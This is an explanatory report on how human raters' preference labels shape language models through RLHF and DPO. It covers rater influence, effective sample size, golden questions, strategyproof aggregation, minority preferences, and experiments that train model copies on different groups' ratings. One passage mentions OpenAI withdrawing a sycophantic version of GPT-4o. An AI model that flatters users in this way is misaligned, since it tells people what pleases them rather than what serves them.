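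Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on several public datasets as well as its own raters' judgements. The safety reward model trained on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so Anthropic's crowdworkers also had some influence on Llama 2, though a count of the people Meta hired would not include them.

For Llama 3, Meta widened the differences between the answers in each pair. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training in which raters compared answers from two different models, which could differ in their training data and in their strengths, such as coding. Meta then trained only on pairs where the rater had called the preferred answer "better" or "significantly better", and discarded those marked "slightly better" or "marginally better". This fits the experimental finding that DPO benefits from pairs with a wide gap in quality, although Meta's researchers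 don't report a control group.

Discarding weak preferences also changes how much each rater counts. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 pairs each. If one uses the top two levels for 80% of pairs and a more reserved rater uses them for 40%, the first contributes 800 labels to training and the second 400, even if they prefer the same answers.

Meta made the prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved, to target areas where the model lagged. Among these early records, this comes closest to choosing prompts by what the model has yet to learn. People reviewed the collected data and revised the prompts between rounds, without a formula for the information in each pair. General English conversation still made up 82% of the comparisons, and other languages made up about 5%.

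Two other choices by Meta affected individual raters' influence. After choosing an answer, raters could rewrite it or ask the model to improve it, and the edited version ranked above both originals. A rater could thus introduce wording that neither model had produced. Meta trained reward models on all the available comparisons but used only the latest batches for DPO, so labels from the final rounds influenced the finished model more directly.

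### Fewer disclosures and more AI labels

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines what developers have published about six families of models, including OpenAI's up to GPT-5, Anthropic's up to Claude 4 and Google's up to Gemini 2.5. Developers mostly explain the format of the labelling task and how they use the labels in training. They disclose much less about how they select and train raters, how raters' backgrounds might affect the labels, how they choose prompts and which data they filter out. Chalkidis criticises recent documents for not disclosing how developers collected human feedback.

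An outsider would need to know how many raters there were, how many labels each supplied and how many of those labels were kept after filtering to estimate one person's share of a model's labels. OpenAI published the number of raters for InstructGPT. Anthropic published the number of raters and roughly how many labels each supplied. Without these figures, nobody outside a company can calculate the effective number of raters, which accounts for how unevenly they shared the work. A developer could publish the number of labels from each rater without naming anyone.

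Chalkidis's audit covers documents, so it can't reveal careful work that a developer kept private. It also ends in September 2025, so it can't show how developers labelled data for the models they released in 2026.

Developers have replaced some human labels. Chalkidis describes a growing reliance on model-generated data, as in Constitutional AI. In deliberative alignment, a similar method for models that reason before answering, developers train on reasoning written by a model instead of by people. Mistral limited this stage of training for its reasoning model, Magistral, to problems with verifiable solutions.

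People wrote only 2.4% of the multilingual example answers used to train Llama 3. Another 34.6% was translated reasoning data, 18.8% was model answers that a reward model had selected, and the rest came from existing datasets. For code, Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples, which cost less than expert labelling. These figures cover only example answers for one 2024 model. The human share of preference labels could be much higher, and the shares for both kinds of data may not hold for current models.

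Human preferences can still influence the labels that AI judges produce. For the Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues gave their AI judges the human-checked examples and nearly the same guidelines they gave their human raters. The judges included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others, which presumably retained some of the preferences of those companies' own raters and may have passed them on to the new labels.

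Users can also replace paid raters. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to choose between. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have little reason to choose carefully. Users may also prefer flattering answers, a concern that became prominent in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Checking for care without filtering opinions

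Paid raters can be careless too. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), people whose work nobody monitors tend to choose at random to save effort, even if they began with good intentions. Developers commonly guard against this by mixing golden questions, which are test items with known answers, into the ordinary work.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study how to choose such questions. One of their models assumes that a rater judges a share θ of items with care and guesses on the rest. If a careful rater gives the expected answer with probability p, then

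chance of the expected answer = θp + (1 − θ)/2

On 20 questions with p = 0.95, a fully careful rater would give about 19 expected answers and a guesser about 10. With p = 0.6, the careful rater would give only about 12, which is hard to distinguish from the guesser's 10. The paper therefore recommends questions that have highly certain answers and look like ordinary items, so that raters can't recognise the test. In a trial with paid online workers, such questions revealed carelessness better than standard attention checks, which are instructions to give a particular response.

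A careful rater with unusual tastes can still fail. Suppose 10 of the 20 questions expect the warmer answer and a rater consistently prefers blunt ones. That rater would miss nearly all of those 10 and get nearly all the others right, scoring about 10, the same as someone guessing. The researchers used a reward model to help find their golden questions. If that model had learned to favour warmth from earlier raters, questions chosen from its most confident predictions could require new raters to share that taste to pass.

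The same problem affects Cai and Li's method for users, who ask their own questions and so can't receive golden ones. They show each user answers from two models, one stronger than the other, and track how often the user prefers the stronger one. If attentive users do so at a rate μ, a user with attentiveness η, from 0 to 1, has

chance of preferring the stronger model = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

With μ = 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user who clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time. The method estimates each user's attentiveness, η, from their choices and trains only on labels from users who seem attentive. But a careful user who likes the weaker model's style might also choose each model half the time, and the method would discard that user's labels as random.

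These clicks alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a personal μ of 0.6, or 20% attentive with a μ of 1. Cai and Li avoid this ambiguity in their main analysis by assuming that every user has the same known μ. They suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts, whose tastes would set the standard for everyone else. When that assumption fails, they suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account.

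Agreement between raters can also be a poor measure of their quality. Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers review one another's conversations, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between replies was harder in those conversations. Filtering by agreement could therefore have removed some of the most valuable raters.

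Developers sometimes deliberately filter raters' opinions. Meta excluded every safety comparison in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because its researchers believed that people would also find safer answers better. The exclusion may have removed many mistakes, but it also meant that no rater could teach the safety reward model to prefer an answer Meta considered unsafe to a safe refusal.

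Cai and Li mention self-consistency checks as another common tool, one that depends less on what the developer or the majority prefers. The developer shows a rater the same pair twice, some time apart. A rater who guesses will give the same answer about half the time, while a careful rater with unusual tastes should usually repeat their choice. But a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either will pass every time.

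## How far one rater or a small pool can move a model in theory

Even careful, honest raters can mislead a developer about what users want, because a small group will differ from the wider population by chance. Collecting more labels from the same group barely reduces this error.

### What 40,000 labels are worth

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a warm answer to a blunt one. Some raters favour warmth more than others, so two labels from one rater tend to be more alike than two labels from different raters. The within-rater correlation, c, measures this likeness. It is 0 if every rater picks the warm answer at the same rate, and 1 if each rater always makes the same choice. When k raters supply m labels each,

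effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)c)

This is the number of labels, each from a different person, that would give an equally precise estimate. The table uses c = 0.1 as an illustration. If raters pick the warm answer half the time on average, this value means that individual raters' rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

| Raters | Labels each | Total labels | Effective sample size | Margin of error (points) |
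|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 396 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 80,000 | 398 | 4.9 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 3,670 | 1.6 |

Doubling the number of labels from the same 40 people adds the equivalent of two independent labels. However many labels they produce, the total can't be equivalent to more than k/c independent labels, which is 400 here. Spreading the original 40,000 labels over ten times as many people makes them equivalent to about nine times as many independent labels.

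The value of c depends on what raters are asked to judge. It should be close to zero when they judge whether a sum is correct, and much higher when they judge tone. The same dataset can therefore be large for one purpose and tiny for another. The formula also relies on the raters being a random sample of the people whose preferences matter, and one vendor's workers may not be.

Raters rarely share the work equally. The effective number of raters accounts for this:

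effective number of raters = 1 / (sum of each rater's squared share of the labels)

Forty raters with equal shares have an effective number of 40. Now suppose that 20 of 200 raters supply 80% of the labels, and that shares are equal within each group. The effective number is then about 31. With c still at 0.1, 40,000 labels from this pool are worth about 308 independent ones, which is less than 40,000 labels would be worth from 40 people who share the work equally.

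According to Anthropic's records, about 20 crowdworkers supplied 80% of the data for its helpful and harmless assistant, so the effective number of raters was at most about 31, however many others took part. Anthropic's study of harmful answers used 324 crowdworkers, but the effective number was at most about 77.

### One honest rater's pull

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that when the reward is linear in fixed features, a model fitted by ordinary training on pooled labels behaves, on average, as if it answered each question by drawing a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. Each rater's chance of being drawn is their share of the labels on that question. The result requires the training pairs to have the same mix of questions as real use, and it holds for the model's average behaviour,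 not for every question separately.

Suppose one rater supplies 4% of the labels and always picks the warm answer, while the other raters split evenly. The share of labels favoring the warm answer rises from 50% to 52%. If she supplied half of the labels on prompts from anxious users, the share for those prompts would be 75%.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge a small shift. If raters choose the warm answer 52% of the time, the reward gap is 0.08. With the drift penalty β set to 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the optimal model gives the warm answer 69% of the time. But if the other raters chose the warm answer 73% of the time, the model would give it almost always, with or without her labels. A single rater therefore has the most influence on questions where the other raters are about evenly split.

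### Labels on selected pairs

Selection can also increase the pull of a single label. In the one-feature warmth example, training has finished when the fitted weight w satisfies

sum over all labels of (outcome − p)x = 0

The outcome is 1 if the warmer answer won and 0 if it lost, and p and x have the same meanings as before. Raising w raises every p, so the sum falls, at a rate equal to the total information in the labels. A new label adds its own (outcome − p)x to the sum, and w has to move to bring the sum back to zero:

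shift in w ≈ (outcome − p)x / total information

If raters choose the warm answer with probability p, the average squared shift in the estimate from one label is p(1 − p)x² divided by the square of the total information. The numerator is the information in one comparison, so the most informative pairs are also the ones whose labels typically move the estimate furthest.

A mistake on such a pair also moves w further, because reversing a label shifts w by about x / total information. Suppose 90% of the available pairs are near ties with x = 0.2, the other 10% have x = 1.73, and w is 1.386 as before. The total information in a thousand random labels is about 32. A developer who selects only the pairs with x = 1.73 needs 139 labels to reach the same total. Reversing one of those 139 shifts w by 0.055, compared with an average of 0.011 for one of the thousand.

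A click that reflects an unusual opinion has the same effect as a mistaken click. On a selected pair in this example, a click for the blunt answer moves w by 0.050, while a click for the warm answer moves it by only 0.005 because the model already assigns that choice a high probability.

These figures assume that the developer uses selection to buy fewer labels. If it bought a thousand selected labels instead, the total information would be about 229, and reversing one label would shift w by 0.008, less than under random sampling. Buying more labels reduces the effect of one mistaken label, but not the effect of a rater who supplies a fixed share of all the labels.

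With many features, rules such as D-optimal design select pairs whose combinations of features earlier labels have not covered. Few other labels bear on those combinations, so a mistake can have a large effect. Suppose only four labels bear on humour, and three favour the joking answer. Reversing one of the three lowers the estimated preference for jokes from 75% to 50%. With 400 labels split in the same proportion, reversing one would lower it only to 74.75%. A developer can reduce the risk by sending each selected pair to several raters, but the extra labels offset part of the saving from selecting pairs.

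### Raters who misreport

A rater who wants to steer the model can label dishonestly. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately, add them up and choose the answer with the highest total. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

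In their simplest example, one rater cares only about warmth and another only about brevity. The first answer scores 0.5 on both, and the second scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on brevity. If both raters report honestly, the totals are 1 and 0.75, so the first answer wins. If the rater who cares about warmth pretends to dislike brevity as much as she likes warmth, the first answer's total drops to 0.5 while the second's stays at 0.75, so she gets the warmer answer.

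A more extreme lie can replace a good answer with a nearly worthless one. The construction that Kleine Buening and colleagues use could, for example, have eleven raters and a maximum weight of 10. Ten raters care only about clarity and the eleventh cares only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. The eleventh rater falsely claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 10, although none of the raters care about them.

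| Answer | Clarity | Warmth | Bullet points | Honest total | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.990 | 0 | 0 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| Bulleted | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 9.95 |

The bulleted answer wins, although its true value to the raters is about 1% of the clear answer's. The eleventh rater can cause this through consistent choices alone, without stating a weight. In the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. A rater with a weight of 1 on clarity picks the clearer of two answers that differ by 1 on clarity only 73% of the time, so someone who always picks the answer with more bullet points appears to care far more about bullet points than that rater does about clarity.

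Several assumptions make this a worst case. The honest raters' preferences are so weak that all ten together only match the most that one rater can claim. If each of them also had a weight of 10, the clear answer would total 99 and the lie would fail. The liar must also know what the others want and which answers are in contention, and one of those answers must stand out on a feature that nobody values. The proof also assumes unlimited labels from every rater, so chance errors don't affect the result.

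The same dishonest rater has much less power under pooled training. If all eleven raters judged only this pair and the eleventh rated honestly, the clear answer would win 71% of the time. If the eleventh always chose the bulleted answer instead, the clear answer would win 66% of the time and still come first.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version of this for raters who always pick the answer they prefer. Pooled training is then strategyproof, because a false vote on any question only moves the model away from the answer the rater prefers. Real raters are less consistent, and someone who would honestly choose the warm answer 60% of the time gains influence by choosing it every time. The proof also requires the training questions to match those in real use, but a selection rule deliberately makes them differ.

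### The price of removing the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof method can perform very badly. They rely on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about elections with at least three possible winners. By this theorem, if a voting rule doesn't use chance and no voter can ever gain by lying, one fixed voter always decides the outcome.

To apply it, they treat each candidate as an answer and each voter as a rater. A rater values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always follow one fixed rater's preferences or only ever choose between two answers.

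Letting one rater decide works badly if the other k − 1 raters find that person's favourite answer worthless and share a favourite that the deciding rater ranks second. The chosen answer then has a total value of 1, while the alternative would have had almost k. Choosing between two fixed answers fails when nobody wants either. Choosing the deciding rater at random doesn't help in the worst case. If all k raters have different favourites but the same second choice, each favourite has a total value of about 1 and the shared second choice has almost k. Every strategyproof method therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in some situation, or 2.5% with 40 raters.

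The bound applies to methods that must work for every possible set of preferences, but real preferences usually overlap. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. In all four cases, letting a random rater decide lost only a limited part of the best achievable total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature instead of adding them up. In the example with eleven raters, the reported weights for bullet points are ten zeros and a 10, so the median is 0. The median for clarity is 1, so the clear answer scores higher. To allow for estimation error, the method calculates a range of plausible weights for each rater and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

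With this method, the upper bound on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks as the number of labels per rater grows, halving when the labels quadruple. The guarantee assumes that the developer can set each feature of the model's behaviour independently, for example making it warmer without making it less brief. Each rater's labels must also cover all the ways the model might behave, since a lie could lead to any of them. The method's total value approaches the best possible only with many raters and very many labels from each. Ignoring constants, the part of the error bound that comes from limited labels is k√(d/n) for k raters, d features and n labels per rater. With 40 raters and ten features, reducing it to 0.1 would take 1.6 million labels per rater.

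Taking the median also discards the preferences of honest minorities. If five of the eleven raters cared intensely about warmth and the other six didn't care at all, the median weight for warmth would be 0.

### What pooling does to a minority

Pooled training ignores how strongly people feel, which limits exaggeration but also loses information. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an assistant that helps students apply to college. About 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The others may need the grant to afford college. The assistant learns from the majority's clicks to leave the grant out, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the rest.

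No method that uses only comparisons can always pick the answer with the higher average value. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to every rater, and a second is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. If the second answer were instead worth 1 and −3 to those halves, its average would be −1. Raters split evenly between the two answers in both cases, so the labels are the same even though a different answer is better on average.

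Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The result holds if there are unlimited labels on pairs chosen uniformly at random and the reward model can give each answer any score. The next table adapts an example from their proof, using three replies to the panicking user.

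| Answer | Value to raters | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal plan | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| Warm reply | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| General tip | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

The plan has by far the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the other answers. The reward model still ranks the warm reply first, against the majority's preference. The warm reply loses to the plan by 40% to 60%, but it beats the general tip by 90% to 10%, which raises its average win rate above the plan's.

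The ranking of the top two answers depends on how often raters see the third, so the rule for selecting pairs can change the winner. A rule that favors near-ties would tend to skip comparisons between the warm reply and the general tip, because their outcome is easy to predict. If raters saw that pair less than half as often as each of the other two pairs, the fitted scores would put the plan first. The theorem doesn't cover selected pairs, but this result follows from the same balance condition that determines w in the warmth example.

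Raters can also gain by lying under the Borda count. Those who love the plan can help it by claiming to prefer the general tip to the warm reply. If just over a tenth of all raters did so, such as five of 40 equal contributors, the warm reply's average win rate would fall below 60% and the plan would come first. The liars benefit when the model always gives its highest-scoring answer, because they never receive the general tip they falsely voted for. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the model chooses between each pair of answers with probabilities that reflect the votes, so raters who lie about two answers get worse results whenever the model chooses between those two.

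Pooling doesn't always harm people with unusual views. If differences between raters act like the same random noise on every answer, the Borda count ranks answers by their average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They propose training the reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. A wide range indicates that something missing from the data divides the raters. When they mixed Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without marking which was which, the text could explain 0.53 of the variation in scores, down from 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness.

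A developer that knows who supplied each label can protect minorities directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total welfare on the condition that no rater's welfare falls below a chosen floor. This amounts to giving extra weight to the raters who would otherwise fall below it. They tested this method on the fitted preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model answers. Ordinary pooling left some of these people worse off than they would have been with a model that chose at random. The floor prevented that, but it lowered average welfare, mainly because a few people's preferences were hard to satisfy without reducing other people's welfare.

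### When a rater's influence is a fault

Whether a developer should try to reduce a rater's influence depends on why it asked for the rater's judgement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they may represent the public, with authority to decide how a model behaves.

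| Role | Who should rate | What disagreement means | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Error | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Error, in most cases | Is this medicine dose correct? |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Part of what the developer wants to measure | Is it offensive to repeat an offensive word from a song? |
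| Authority | A random, representative group | A conflict that needs a fair decision | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election? |

If the raters' role is to apply the designers' judgement, one rater is enough, provided that person judges as the designers would. Coyne thinks InstructGPT's raters had this role, partly because OpenAI screened its contractors for agreement with its researchers. In that case, a contractor's taste would be an error where it differed from the designers', even if most users shared it. On factual questions, giving one expert more weight than ten hurried raters may improve the model, so unequal influence isn't a fault in itself.

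The effective sample size matters most when raters provide evidence about a community's preferences. Removing raters who disagree with the rest would make the pool look more consistent but make the estimate of the community's preferences worse. Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for pipelines that ignore a minority's preferences when those preferences matter ethically, and suggests that one cause is treating the minority's labels as noise.

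Authority is a stricter standard than influence. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority, and that a group gains it only if it is representative and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. On this view, it would presumably be a fault for 20 people to cast 80% of the votes even if everyone else would have voted the same way. A measure of influence would not show this fault, because the model would be the same either way.

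Developers often mix these roles. According to Coyne, Anthropic mostly treated its crowdworkers as independent sources of evidence, but its researchers also discussed hard cases with them, which made them less independent. OpenAI told its contractors to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying whose idea of harm to apply. Some contractors may have followed what they thought was company policy and others their own views, so part of the measured disagreement between raters may come from the instructions. Coyne also warns that a company can shift responsibility for its model's behaviour onto "representative" raters while still choosing those raters and deciding which labels count.

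Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities, so a developer might consult experts about doses and a random sample of the public about political questions. Many labels are hard to assign to a single quality. Coyne leaves tone largely to the designers because the product is theirs, but a blunt reply to a panicking user could also do harm, so a rater who picks the warmer answer may be judging tone or harm.

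## Experiments that change who labels or how they label

In theory, a rater's taste matters most on questions where the other raters are about evenly split. To find out how much it matters in practice, researchers have different groups of raters label similar answers. Some studies use the ratings only to work out which finished model each group would choose. Others train a copy of the same model on each group's ratings and compare how the copies behave.

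### Panels that choose between finished models

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, saw answers from up to four models and rated each on a slider, which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Some participants formed samples that roughly matched the UK and US censuses. PRISM's raters chose among many working chat models, unlike OpenAI's held-out raters, who had compared InstructGPT with a much weaker model.

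The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral's model of the same size rose seven places among those in Africa. Subject matter also affected the ranking. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of the regional differences may therefore come from what people chose to discuss. But Kirk and colleagues found that preferences differed even among people who had asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists.

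The researchers then simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a census-matched sample, found the model each panel rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited the whole sample. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the whole sample less well.

Chance alone would produce this pattern. Suppose one model scores 3 points higher than another on average, and the difference between a single rater's scores for the two models has a standard deviation of 35 points. A panel of 10 raters would then favour the better model about 61% of the time, and a panel of 100 about 80%.

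Making a panel larger doesn't make up for drawing it from a narrow group. A panel of 100 American men gave worse results for the US sample as a whole than a panel of 100 people drawn from the full sample. Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to do better for the whole sample than representative panels, but they did worse for people who weren't white.

Many people would have preferred a different model, whichever one a panel picked. When US participants saw the most popular model's answer beside three others, they rated it highest only 45% of the time. Random choice would give 25%.

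These panels could only accept or reject a model as it was. Raters whose judgements train a model can change how it behaves, but training also combines their judgements with other raters'.

### Training copies of a model on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied both who rated the answers and how the ratings were processed, so the two effects can be compared. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for qualities that included toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety training, so that raters would see some bad ones. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed in roughly 85% of cases.

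Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. Conservatives saw more emotional awareness in them than liberals did, and Black participants saw more than white participants did. The researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups and used DPO to train a separate copy of a model on each group's ratings. They did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the copies' answers.

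The table compares the effect of changing the raters with the effect of changing the method. In every row, the first option produced the less toxic or more emotionally aware model. A value of 0.01 is one percentage point. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another.

| Change | Effect on toxicity | Effect on emotional awareness |
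|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 | No clear effect |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | No clear effect | 0.049 |
| White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' | No clear effect | 0.046 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | 0.044 | Not tested |
| All ratings instead of the majority's | 0.084 | Not tested |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 | Not tested |
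| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

For toxicity, changing the raters had a smaller effect than any of the changes in method. For emotional awareness, the raters' politics or ethnicity mattered almost as much as the choice between DPO and GRPO.

Some of the methods also left less data to train on. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 toxicity ratings, but only about 260 answers would have had unanimous ratings. That difference alone could explain why training on unanimous ratings did so little. Having less data can't fully explain the weakness of majority voting, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked nearly as well as keeping all the ratings. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.242 for all ratings and 0.158 for majority voting. An average preserves some of the minority's view. For example, ratings of 1, 1 and 5 average to 2 after rounding, while a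 majority vote records a 1.

The two-point scale also lost data, because the researchers made it by dropping neutral ratings and merging the rest. Their test therefore measures how much information a coarser scale discards, not how people's answers might change if they saw only two options.

Raters within each of Ali and colleagues' groups disagreed considerably about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing one group with another changes only the average judgment, so two individual raters could easily differ by more than two groups do.

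A single AI judge also scored all the trained models. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the way it scores emotional awareness may be closer to one group's judgments than another's. The scores show that the models behaved differently, but not that liberals' ratings produced a better model.

### Ratings and rankings

Similar raters can also favour different models depending on whether they score answers separately or compare them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of judgement on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. People scored each answer from 1 to 7 in one format, and in the other they picked the better of two answers or called them equal.

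The researchers converted the scores into comparisons, so that an answer scoring 5 beat one scoring 4. Of 500 comparisons by people, 58% had different results in the two formats. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that judged many more pairs, was inconsistent about as often, at 59.4%. Bansal and colleagues found that people tended to give high scores to answers packed with information, but gave more weight to accuracy when they compared two answers directly.

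The 58% figure overstates how often people reversed their preferences, because it also counts someone as inconsistent if they give both answers a 6 and then pick one in a direct comparison. Different people also disagree when they use the same format. On direct comparisons, one person's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie.

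Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements because they had too few from people. They had Alpaca write several answers to each prompt and used each reward model to pick the best. People compared these picks and Alpaca's ordinary answers with a reference model's answers.

When people judged by direct comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, while the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people gave separate scores, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4 points and the score-trained model by 5. That 1-point difference is too small to show that scores are better training data when people will evaluate the model by scoring it. But the comparison-trained model had a clear advantage only under direct comparison, so a developer who used just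 one evaluation method would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one it was.

The format also affects how much each rater contributes. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that PRISM's scores allow training on every pair of answers, whereas some datasets record only which of four answers a rater liked best. Choosing one of four gives three preference pairs instead of six, because the order of the other three is unknown. If a developer combined the two kinds of data and counted every pair equally, a rater who scored answers could have twice the weight of one who chose a favourite.

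### Answers that are too alike

Raters can't teach a model a preference if the answers they see don't differ on it. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some raters would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, both groups may choose based on something else, such as length.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this happens often. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday prompts and answers that reflected different values. People within each country varied widely. But nearly all of the 21 language models in the study leaned towards secular values and self-expression when they answered in English, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model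 wrote four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. The figure rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four answers that represented diverse values.

To see how this affects training, the researchers had an AI judge built on GPT-4o choose the answers to PRISM prompts that best fitted one set of values, such as traditional ones. They then trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on those choices. Fine-tuning hardly shifted the models towards the chosen values when the answers were ones that a single model had written independently, or PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and win rates against the starting versions were close to chance. With the deliberately varied answers, the win rates rose to between about 70% and 90%.

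The AI judge supplied every label, which gave it more control than any member of a real rater pool has, yet its labels barely changed the models when the answers were similar. The judge also scored the finished models, so any mistakes in how it judged traditional values would have affected both the labels and the scores. Such mistakes can't easily explain the gap between the datasets, since the judge was the same for all of them.

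Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, then used varied answers to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how a group divides on one question. In most other preference datasets, only one person judges each prompt. The training experiment used AI labels, however, so it doesn't show how much models would differ if they were trained on labels from different Community Alignment raters.

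Communities' preferences may overlap a great deal when they judge answers not designed to divide them. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) studied votes on comments in 187 Reddit forums. They trained one set of reward models on over a million pairs of comments without the forum's name, and another set with it. Including the name raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.2% on politics, from 63.3% to 64.5% on gender and sexuality, and by only 0.1 points on science.

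These small gains suggest that most of what the reward models could predict was common to all the forums. But a post about gun laws may reveal which forum it comes from even if the forum isn't named, so the test probably understates the differences between communities. When Kumar and colleagues trained language models with the forum's name as input, giving them the wrong name made their answers worse.

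### Feedback from two political audiences

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* by choosing questions that divide people and training heavily on the answers. They simulated two audiences from US opinion surveys, one with 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other with the reverse. They used DPO to train two copies of the same model, one on each audience's preferences, and tested both on 160 new survey questions that divided the parties.

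The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions, or about 65 of the 160. The figure was 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. Randomness in training could cause some of these differences. But in all five runs with each model, the copy that learned from the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, the chance of this happening in all five runs of a given model would be 1 in 32.

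The effect also spread to subjects missing from the training data. When the researchers left out a whole area, such as economic policy, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on about 40% of the questions in the left-out areas. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other two models.

The simulation exaggerates how united each party is, because every simulated Democrat prefers whichever available answer has the most support among Democrats. Suppose 60% of real Democrats and 40% of real Republicans choose answer A over answer B. In the simulation, all the Democrats choose A and all the Republicans choose B, so A gets 90% of the votes from one audience and 10% from the other. If real people voted, A would get 58% from the first audience and 42% from the second, which would put much less pressure on the copies to diverge.

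With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral, so a developer's training settings can determine whether a large difference between raters has a large effect or almost none.

Törnberg and colleagues also had the copies share some of their feedback, using a smaller Qwen model and one run per condition. As they replaced more of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole population, the proportion of questions on which the copies disagreed fell steadily.

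| Feedback from the whole population | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

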